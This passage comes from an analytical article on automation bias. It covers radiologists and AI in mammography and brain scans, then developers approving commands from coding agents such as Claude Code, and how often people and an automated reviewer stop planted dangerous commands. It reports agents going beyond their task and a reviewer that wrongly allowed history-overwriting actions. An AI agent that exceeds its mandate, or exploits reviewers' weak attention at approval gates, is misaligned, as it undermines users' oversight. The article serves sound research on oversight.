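Cameras tracked the readers' eyes. When the AI had missed a cancer, their gaze settled on slightly fewer points per second (0.44 instead of 0.47). When it had raised a false alarm, each look was slightly shorter (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). The researchers' abstract links the shorter looks to false alarms, as do the passages Hall (2026) quotes from the paper in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, but AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* links them to missed cancers.

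Taib and colleagues conclude that readers searched less when the AI did not mark the cancer. That is plausible, but gaze measures changed by only about 5%, while detection fell by almost half. Some readers may have looked straight at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. If so, making people look longer would not be enough.

When the AI wrongly marked something suspicious on healthy women's mammograms, readers correctly passed 39% of the women with the AI, but only 21% unaided. This may be because a low score next to a mark reassures people more than the mark alarms them. In one example in AuntMinnie's report, the marks on a healthy woman's mammogram scored between 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall her when they read unaided, but only two did with the AI.

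The readers may also have been stricter about recalls in the second round for some reason other than the AI, which would have lowered sensitivity too. Everyone read without the AI first, so the study can't separate such a change from the AI's influence. With ten readers and 14 missed cancers, the size of the fall in sensitivity is uncertain, but its direction agrees with a study of earlier detection software cited by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, in which radiologists were more likely to miss abnormalities that the software had missed.

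Radiologists can still detect cancer more accurately with AI support, as they did in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025). They also spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. That focus becomes a problem when the cancer is in a part that the AI left unmarked.

### False alarms on brain scans

Experienced radiologists seem to resist a false alarm from an AI better than a false all-clear. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI system and once without. The system gave a false alarm on half the scans. As in the experiment by Dratsch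 and colleagues, the radiologists first saw cases that the system had got right, in this study five, to build their trust.

The table shows how the radiologists judged the spots the AI had wrongly marked. Each group had three people, who gave 30 ratings under each condition.

| Radiologists | Certain there was no aneurysm, unaided | Certain, with AI | Advised another MRI scan, unaided | Advised another, with AI |
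|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

The false alarms clearly swayed only the inexperienced radiologists, who also gained the most from the AI. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. On average across all nine radiologists, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%, specificity stayed at 79%, and reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds per scan.

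The researchers did not test aneurysms that the AI had missed, though that would have matched an approval gate more closely. The radiologists' comments suggest that such misses could be hard to catch. Many assumed that the system's makers had tuned it to overlook very little, so they worried little about what it might have missed. A developer who assumes that an agent would have flagged anything dangerous has the same reason not to worry about what it didn't flag.

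### The right category but the wrong plan

People can also recognise a problem and still act on the AI's advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), 20 radiology residents judged 15 invented breast cases, which ChatGPT wrote as text reports and two specialists checked. Each case came with an "AI estimated malignancy risk", a percentage that either fitted the case or was far too high or too low. The residents gave each case a BI-RADS category and chose a plan, such as a biopsy or a return to yearly screening.

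| Residents | Category correct, right estimate | Category correct, wrong estimate | Plan correct, right estimate | Plan correct, wrong estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Years 1–3 | 57% | 39% | 77% | 45% |
| Years 4–5 | 88% | 85% | 91% | 89% |

Wrong estimates barely affected the senior residents, all of whom had completed a rotation in breast imaging. The junior residents did much worse, especially when the estimate made a cancer look harmless. They chose the right plan for 23 of 25 cancers when the estimate was right and for 12 of 25 when it was wrong.

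When the estimate was wrong, the residents still gave the correct category 93 times, but in 18 of those cases (19%) they chose a plan that followed the wrong estimate. The researchers see this as handing responsibility for the decision to the AI. Nobody saw the same case twice, though, so the study can't show that the estimate changed a plan that would otherwise have been right.

The researchers also report that the opposite combination, a wrong category with the right plan, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations, but this is inconsistent with their totals. The residents chose 101 correct plans when the estimate was wrong. At most 75 of these could have accompanied a correct category, so at least 26 of the 150 evaluations (17%) had this combination.

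The junior residents' results are better evidence that plans depended on the estimate. Wrong estimates lowered their accuracy by 32 percentage points for plans and 19 for categories. When the estimate for a cancer was right, they chose the right plan 23 times out of 25 but the right category only 11 times. They may have taken the plan from the estimate whether or not they understood the case.

Many residents also doubted the wrong estimates. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence was 2 in the wrong estimates and 4 in the right ones. Doubting a suggestion evidently doesn't always stop people from following it, so a test that asks developers to label commands as safe or dangerous could overestimate how many dangerous commands they would refuse.

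The senior residents' resistance seems to conflict with the eye-tracking study, in which readers with far more experience missed many of the cancers the AI had missed. The difference may be due to the tasks, since the residents read a description of the suspicious findings and only had to judge them, while the screening readers had to find them first. Experience may help less when an all-clear discourages people from searching. At an approval gate, the evidence is sometimes visible in the command itself, but sometimes the person must look for it, for example by checking what else is in a folder the agent wants to delete.

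### Warnings, explanations and stated confidence

A programme could hide the AI's suggestion until the reader has decided. Researchers have also tried to make people more critical of suggestions that stay in view.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested both warnings and explanations. Some radiologists watched a video about AI's pitfalls, while others watched one about its benefits, one about both, or none. In a separate comparison, some saw only the AI's suggestion. Others also got a heatmap, which colours the areas of the image that supposedly led to the suggestion, or a heatmap and a chart of the features behind it. Neither the videos nor the explanations significantly affected the radiologists' errors. The radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of cases but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%, so the chart had little chance to help.

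Longer training does not reliably protect people either. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Doctors given language-model advice with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those given advice without planted errors. The trial had no comparison group of doctors who hadn't taken the course, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* reports a simulation with lung scans in which the type of introductory tutorial made no significant difference to radiologists' assessments.

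Heatmaps did better in a study led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category. When the radiologists saw the suggestions before deciding, they followed the wrong ones in 65 of 180 cases (36%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (18%) with them. The most experienced radiologists still followed about one in six wrong suggestions.

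That is the largest improvement in any of these studies, but it should be treated with caution. The heatmap readings came last, after the radiologists had seen the mammograms twice. The researchers had also changed only the AI's suggestion, not its underlying analysis, so the heatmap probably still reflected the original result and could expose the planted error. When an AI makes its own mistake, its heatmap may repeat that mistake. Likewise, an agent that misunderstands what a command will do may repeat the mistake when it explains the command.

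Explanations can also make people more willing to agree with AI advice. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global* describes a chest X-ray experiment that compared local explanations, which highlight the relevant part of the X-ray, with global ones, which show similar images from other cases. When the advice was right, doctors were correct 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. Local explanations gave no protection when the advice was wrong. Doctors were then correct only 23.6% of the time, compared with 26.1% with global explanations. Doctors who got local explanations followed the advice more often and spent less time considering it, as RSNA's *AI influences diagnostic decisions* (2024) also reports.

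In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch suggests showing how confident the system is. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, showing a heatmap together with the AI's certainty raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.8%, while a heatmap alone did not help. The certainty level also had the most influence on whether radiologists changed their minds. Stated confidence should therefore help if the AI is less certain when it is wrong, but it could also make a confident mistake more persuasive. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, a study of AI outlines on spine scans, doctors who saw the AI's uncertainty trusted its work more and reviewed it in 39 seconds instead of 45, but this isn't evidence that they caught more errors.

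*Is a score enough?* proposes showing how often the AI is wrong at each score. For a low score, this would include the false omission rate, which is the share of cases passed at that threshold that turn out to have the disease. An approval gate could likewise show how many past actions with a given safety score later caused harm. The proposal is still a hypothesis, and applying it to agents would require a reliable record of past harm.

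Telling people that the first opinion came from an AI may also help. In the double-reading experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers corrected the AI's errors in 19.1% of cases when they knew who or what had read first, compared with 13.6% when they did not. Across the whole experiment, with human and AI first readers combined, 193 of the 213 corrections removed a false alarm and only 20 caught a missed cancer, so the result is weak evidence about missed cancers. The label may not matter in every setting. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert.

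Dratsch also recommends making people feel accountable for their decisions, but the effect depends on what they expect to be blamed for. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI alarm for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Fear of blame pushed them towards the AI's answer, because overruling the AI would look worse if it later proved right. A developer who expects to be blamed for delaying work, but not for approving the agent's recommendation, has a similar reason to approve it.

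## German and Swedish screening: AI labels shown before or after the reader decides

In most of the experiments with planted errors, radiologists saw the AI's answer while they were still deciding. A screening programme can show it at a different time. Some German radiologists have used software that labels some mammograms "normal" before anyone reads them and alerts the radiologist about others only after they have reached a decision.

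Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The study is known as PRAIM, and some of its authors work for Vara, which makes the AI software. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram separately. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist and decide whether to recall the woman.

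### A label before reading, an alert afterwards

The software scores every mammogram and tags the least suspicious 57% as "normal" in the worklist, the list of cases waiting for a reader. The most suspicious 1.5% have no tag at first. If the radiologist calls one of them normal, the software shows an alert and marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist must accept or reject the suggestion. The remaining 40% or so get neither a tag nor an alert.

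Radiologists could use this software or their usual program. The AI group consists of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the software. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half of the extra cancers had not spread into the surrounding tissue, so some might never have caused harm.

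The alert led directly to 204 cancer diagnoses:

| | Examinations | Share of the row above |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI found the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 | |
| Radiologist called it normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled after the discussion | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer | 204 | 38% |

These 204 cancers made up 12% of all those found in the AI group. Recalls that began with an alert also led to a cancer diagnosis more often than the group's recalls overall (38% against 14.5%). Radiologists would probably have found some of the 204 without the alerts, although Eisemann and colleagues write that they would have missed them all. Every woman had two readers, and for 59% of the AI group only one of them was using the software, so the other might have flagged some of these cancers anyway.

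An alert that appears after radiologists have first read the images cannot distract them from that reading. This timing also leaves a record of what they thought before they saw the AI's opinion, so the researchers could count the decisions it changed. But radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and the study had not yet followed the women in those cases long enough to show how many had cancer.

### Radiologists chose their software by the label

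Radiologists could see the "normal" tag in the worklist before they opened a case, and some used it to organise their work. The software had a tab that showed only the "normal" cases, one after another, for faster reading. Some radiologists read all of these in a row, then switched to their usual program for the rest.

They did this because the AI software at first could not enlarge all four images together, which helps with suspicious cases, and because the discussion was easier if both readers had marked their findings in the same program. As a result, the AI group contained too many women who were unlikely to have cancer. The AI had labelled 59.4% of the women in that group normal, compared with 53.3% in the other group.

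The researchers had to abandon their planned analysis and used a method called overlap weighting instead. They estimated how likely each examination was to end up in the AI group, given its label and which radiologists read it, and gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group. For example, if a pair of radiologists uses the AI software for 90 of 100 "normal" cases, each of those 90 counts as 0.1 of a case and each of the other ten as 0.9, so both groups add up to nine. The weighting changed the results considerably.

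| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Other group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found, before weighting | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before weighting | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The AI group had more "normal" women, which should have lowered its recall rate, but its rate before weighting was higher than the other group's. Radiologists who recall many women must therefore have used the AI software more. Weighting can correct for that, but not for a radiologist who switched programs because a particular image looked worrying. The researchers also ran their model on a placebo, where the true effect should be zero, and got an effect of 0.8%, but with a margin of error of more than ten percentage points. The increase in cancers found is plausible, especially given the count of 204, but its size is less certain than it would be in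 a randomised trial.

The label could also have made radiologists less likely to notice cancers the AI had missed. The AI scored the mammograms of both groups, so the published counts allow a rough check of this among the women it labelled normal.

| Women the AI labelled normal | AI group | Other group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed by the radiologists | 5.2% | 5.1% |
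| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Biopsies per 10,000 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists found only a little more than half as many of these cancers when at least one of them was using the AI software. Anchoring on the label would produce such a gap, but the last row is based on 20 cancers in one group and 25 in the other, so the gap could be due to chance. Radiologists who switched to their usual program for a closer look at something suspicious would also have shifted cancers from one column to the other. If the label did cause the whole gap, it led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, far fewer than the alert helped them find.

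The researchers expected the label to prevent some false alarms by making radiologists hesitate to recall a woman whom the AI had cleared. The raw recall rates show no such effect, although the two columns come from different radiologists.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on cases labelled normal and 30 seconds on those without a label. The label's effect on speed is unknown, because easy cases take less time anyway and nobody timed the other group. About one in 7,700 of the cases labelled normal led to a cancer diagnosis, so a radiologist who read 5,000 of them a year would find a cancer roughly every 18 months.

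Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the cases the AI labelled normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have read 57% fewer mammograms. On those figures, having radiologists read these cases added little, but the label may have made them read less thoroughly.

An early label can influence a person's verdict on a case. It also affected which cases the radiologists read together, how long they spent and which tools they used. If an approval gate labels some of an agent's requests as low risk, the person reviewing them may similarly approve all of those at once.

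### One reader or two, depending on the AI's score

Researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial used labels that an AI assigned before anyone read the mammograms to decide how many people should read each one. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the method and the results for the first 80,000 women in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. A computer assigned each woman at random to AI-supported reading or to the usual two readers. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms they would read.

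In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and those with a score of 10 also had an informed second reader. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but only after the radiologist had looked at the unmarked images.

| Risk score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer |
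|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

This arrangement cut the number of readings by 44%, from 83,231 to 46,345, and concentrated second readings on the 7% of women who had 85% of the detected cancers.

Lång and colleagues write that they wanted to take advantage of the bias that AI introduces. They expected radiologists to be stricter about recalling women with low scores, which would prevent false alarms, and quicker to recall those with high scores, which would prevent misses. There is a sound argument for this, because the evidence a reader needs depends on how common cancer is:

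odds of cancer after seeing the image = odds before × strength of the evidence

Suppose a radiologist recalls a woman once the chance of cancer reaches 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. For a woman with a score of 10, whose odds start at about 1 to 13, a finding that triples the odds is nearly enough for recall. For a woman with a score of 7 or less, the finding would have to multiply the odds by about 1,300. A reader who follows this rule will make fewer mistakes overall as long as the scores are accurate on average. But the rule also makes it very hard to catch cancers with low scores, for which the human reader is the only safeguard.

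The radiologists often overrode high scores. The researchers had told them to recall the 1% of women with the highest risk unless the AI was obviously wrong, but they recalled only 189 of the 490 women in that category. Of those 189, 136 had cancer. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups, which Lång and colleagues take as a sign that the scores caused no harmful automation bias. False alarms can reveal too much trust in high scores, but too much trust in low scores would lead to missed cancers, which take two years to appear.

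*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports this follow-up for all 105,915 women in the analysis. The counts in the table are from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
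| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading would lead to many more interval cancers, and the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This rules out an increase above that limit but does not establish a decrease. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 against 59).

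Sensitivity rose significantly (p = 0.031), mostly because radiologists found more cancers at screening. Even if the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, the 338 detected cancers would have given a sensitivity of 78.4%. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared in the next two years. Many of the other additional cancers may have been slow-growing tumours that would have been found at a later screening, or never.

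One reader with AI support could replace two for more than nine in ten women without a large rise in missed cancers, which is encouraging for approval gates. But the trial tested the scores, the marks and the allocation of readers together, so it cannot show what effect the visible scores had on their own. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a laboratory study, gives some indication. With AI support in view, radiologists' sensitivity fell from 84% to 78% and their specificity rose from 67% to 85%. Their d′, a measure of how well they told cancers from healthy breasts, rose from about 1.4 to 1.8, but they also needed stronger evidence before flagging a cancer and so missed more of them.

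Many Swedish regions have already started to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

### When only the AI raises a flag

In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI system each judged the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). During this first reading, neither radiologist could see the other's decision or the AI's. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it, now with access to all the AI's scores and marks.

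Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

| Readers | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with the AI would have led to 21% more flags, but 4% fewer recalls and 11 more cancers found. Here the AI was more useful than a second radiologist. Imaging Technology News (2024) reports that the hospital has since replaced one of its two readers with the AI.

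The recalls depended on the discussion, and the panel treated the AI's flags differently from human readers' flags. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results of a later analysis by Dembrower's team. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Who flagged the case | Recalled by the panel | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
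|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

In the top two rows, one reader flagged the exam and two did not. The panel was three times as likely to recall the woman when that one reader was a radiologist rather than the AI, even though a lone flag from the AI led to a cancer diagnosis about twice as often. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that panel members were inclined to dismiss the AI's flags because they knew that two colleagues had already found nothing.

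Distrust of the AI is one explanation, but the researchers also say that its findings may look less obvious to a radiologist. Some human flags may also have reflected a lump that the woman had reported, which the AI could not take into account. The panel may have picked out the few convincing cases and correctly dismissed the rest, so the 22% does not prove that it was too strict. Only follow-up of the roughly 1,800 women whom the AI alone had flagged and the panel cleared can show whether it was, and that follow-up was still to come in March 2025.

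The Stockholm panel had to weigh the AI's flag against two human verdicts of "normal", whereas the radiologists who followed wrong AI suggestions in the experiments had nobody else's opinion to consider. The panel's behaviour therefore need not contradict those experiments. When a warning arrives after people have cleared a case, reviewers have to weigh it against that earlier judgement, even if they did not make it themselves.

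### Advice shown only after a disagreement

Researchers need a task with known correct answers to measure how often people are right to resist a late warning. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 86 people to decide whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice from an AI system that was right 92.5% of the time. Participants judged 40 pairs without advice, 40 with the advice visible from the start, and 40 in which they answered first, saw the advice only if it contradicted them, and could then change their answer. The researchers had warned them that the AI might be wrong.

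The published percentages imply these results for every 1,000 pairs that people judged before seeing any advice:

| First answer | AI | Pairs | Final answer |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Right | Right | 827 | No advice shown, all right |
| Wrong | Right | 98 | 58 corrected, 40 still wrong |
| Right | Wrong | 56 | 47 still right, 9 now wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 19 | No advice shown, all wrong |

People who had been right kept their answer 84% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted them, but people who had been wrong also kept theirs 41% of the time when the AI offered the correct answer. Nearly half of all those who kept their answer were wrong. People who rightly rejected the advice were more confident than people who wrongly rejected it, so confidence gave some indication of who was right.

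The late advice still helped on balance, raising the share of right answers from 88% to 93%. That was slightly better than the AI alone, but not significantly better than showing the advice from the start.

Deciding first did not protect people from the AI's mistakes, either. People gave the AI's wrong answer on 21 of every 1,000 pairs of faces when they saw its advice from the start, and on 28 when they saw it only after disagreeing with the AI. On 19 of those 28, they had made the same mistake as the AI, so nothing prompted them to look again. Kokje and colleagues note that late advice leads to fewer of these errors if the shared mistakes are left out, but this removes the hardest pairs from only one side of the comparison. The AI was wrong on nine of the 120 pairs, so the result may also depend on a few unusual faces.

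This kind of alert can therefore catch a person's mistake only if the AI does not make the same one. At an approval gate, the agent has already judged its own proposal acceptable, so it would not raise an alert when the person approves it. The alert would have to come from a separate check, preferably one that makes different mistakes than the agent does.

In another of the team's experiments, 80 participants could press a key to see the advice, and they did so for 27% of the pairs. They followed the advice more readily when they had asked for it, presumably because they were unsure. Their overall accuracy was about the same as when they always saw it.

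The participants in the face-matching experiment were not experts, half the pairs showed two different men, and the answers had few consequences. Screening radiologists are more skilled and see far fewer positive cases, so they may stick to their own decisions more or less often than the participants did. Radiologists in the German study rejected 52% of the alerts, and the face-matching participants rejected 56%.

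## Developers shown a dangerous command to approve

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the developer for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a mode introduced in March 2026, in which a second AI model reviews actions in the developer's place and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic then tested whether this second model catches more dangerous actions than people do.

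### One planted command per person

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results of a coding study for which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

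Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

People have done much better in other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry approved or refused every action of a simulated assistant over one scripted day. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands against the clock. The game has recorded 409,000 decisions.

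| | Harmful actions among those shown | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions let through |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic, paid testers | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 94.1% |
| Wauters, game players | About 34% | About 66% | No overall figure |

Harmful actions were common in the last two, and the game's players knew they were looking for threats, whereas Anthropic's testers were shown one dangerous command without warning. Novices searching baggage images also miss more targets when targets are rare, so rarity may explain part of the gap, although the people and the actions differed too. Many of the testers could probably have recognised the danger if they had been looking for it, since the game's players missed only 12% of the most obviously destructive commands.

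But the players' vigilance also led them to refuse safe commands. They rejected 45% of requests to run a harmless command that clears out old build files. Only one player in five caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

### Fatigue explains few of the misses

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The company calls this approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention after seeing many prompts. The drop is much steeper than in English breast screening, where readers' recall rate fell by about a third over 200 mammograms.

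Even so, fatigue during the session accounts for few of the misses. If all the testers had refused at the early rate of 17%, about 179 of them would have stopped the command instead of 143. Breaks or shorter sessions might have prevented about 36 of the 910 mistaken approvals. Developers can also use a sandbox, which confines the agent to one part of the computer and, according to Anthropic's figure in InfoQ (2026), cuts the number of prompts by 84%. That would save developers many clicks, but testers who had seen few prompts still approved five dangerous commands in six. Some may already have acquired the habit of approving in their own work.

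Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized how late the command appeared. If it did not, testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. With only one command per person, we also cannot tell whether 143 testers were always careful or every tester was careful about one time in seven.

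Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so readers cannot tell whether the later testers had stopped reading the commands or had shifted their threshold for refusing them.

Suppose the testers refused 3% of harmless commands at the start, and their refusals of dangerous commands then fell from 17% to 5%. If the cause was a shifted threshold, the bell-curve model behind d′ predicts that refusals of harmless commands would fall to about 0.5%. If some testers had simply stopped reading and approved everything, both rates would fall by the same proportion, and testers would refuse about 0.9% of harmless commands. A study would need very many harmless prompts to distinguish 0.5% from 0.9%, and several planted commands per person to track how each person changes.

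### The person and the machine as a pair

We can treat the automated reviewer as a first reader and the tester as a blinded second reader. Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that the reviewer allowed. The remaining counts can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
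| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught six of the machine's 116 misses, so c in the pair formula is 5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%. The formula gives 89.0% + 11.0% × 5.2%, or 89.6%, for the two together, so the person adds just over half a percentage point. By comparison, blinded Dutch radiologists caught 33% of the cancers their colleagues had missed.

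If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the machine's, they would have caught about 16 of the machine's 116 misses instead of six. They refused 15% of the commands that the machine blocked and 5% of those it allowed, so the commands it missed were generally harder for people to recognise too. This evidence would be weaker if the 116 misses involved only a few different commands, because each command would then be counted many times.

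With the roles reversed, the second reader is extremely useful. The machine caught 800 of the 910 commands that testers had approved, or 88%.

People who routinely checked commands after the machine did would thus have to review about 176 dangerous commands to stop one more. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, they would have to answer about 176,000 prompts for each extra catch. At the roughly eight seconds Yan's participants took per decision, that would take about 385 hours. The calculation leaves out the harmless commands that people would wrongly refuse.

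Results in practice could be even worse, because the testers did not know what the machine had decided. Developers who knew that it had already cleared a command would have a reason to relax. They would also see dangerous commands about one-ninth as often, since the machine would have removed most of them.

A developer should be well placed to notice when an agent's action goes beyond what they asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* examines actions that the reviewer wrongly allowed in earlier tests. In most of them, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. In one example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the change's recorded history. The person who gave the instruction knows whether it was meant to go that far. Testers in an artificial project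 know much less about what was intended, so the study may underestimate how many of these mistakes a developer who reads the approval prompt could catch.

The automated reviewer itself did better in Anthropic's tests when the company withheld the agent's own explanation of its actions.

Letting people overrule the machine is riskier than leaving out their second look. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands decisions back to the developer. If developers then decided as the testers did, they would uphold only 137 of every 937 correct blocks. Knowing that the reviewer had objected should make them more careful, but one of Yan's other groups gives little reassurance. A model screened the 18 actions and passed only ten to the 44 people in this group, including all seven that went too far. Seeing fewer prompts did not make them stricter, as they approved 46% of the seven,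 compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action.

### What an approval rate can show

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to the August article. The figure in the March post was 93%. Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe.

A high approval rate is poor evidence of inattention, since a perfect reviewer who saw one dangerous command in every 1,000 would approve 99.9% of commands. Approval of the planted commands is much better evidence, because developers should have refused them.

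Users' settings are also more informative than the approval rate. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off, so the 97% approval rate leaves those sessions out.

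Developers report the same habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 34% said they had become less careful over time and 21% said they approved requests by default. Fewer than half believed they read requests carefully. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after a run of similar requests.

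Salerno and colleagues warn that people may approve repeatedly because they are tired or facing deadlines, not because they have a settled preference. Tools that learn from past approvals what to allow in future could therefore turn a tired developer's habit into a standing rule.

Developers who review code carefully are not much more careful about approval prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Code review cannot make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

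Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. In both surveys, volunteers reported their own behaviour.

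### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of permission prompts, so people evidently do object at some approval gates.

A plan gives developers more to judge than a single command does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what different gates display and finds that the most common kind, a prompt with a raw command on a single line, gives the least information. Such a prompt may not show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 31 of the 290 user reports it analyses partly to uninformative prompts, including short commands that run a whole script. The command that players missed most often in Wauters's game also ran a script. The log just above the prompt showed the script's contents, but 65% of players still approved the command.

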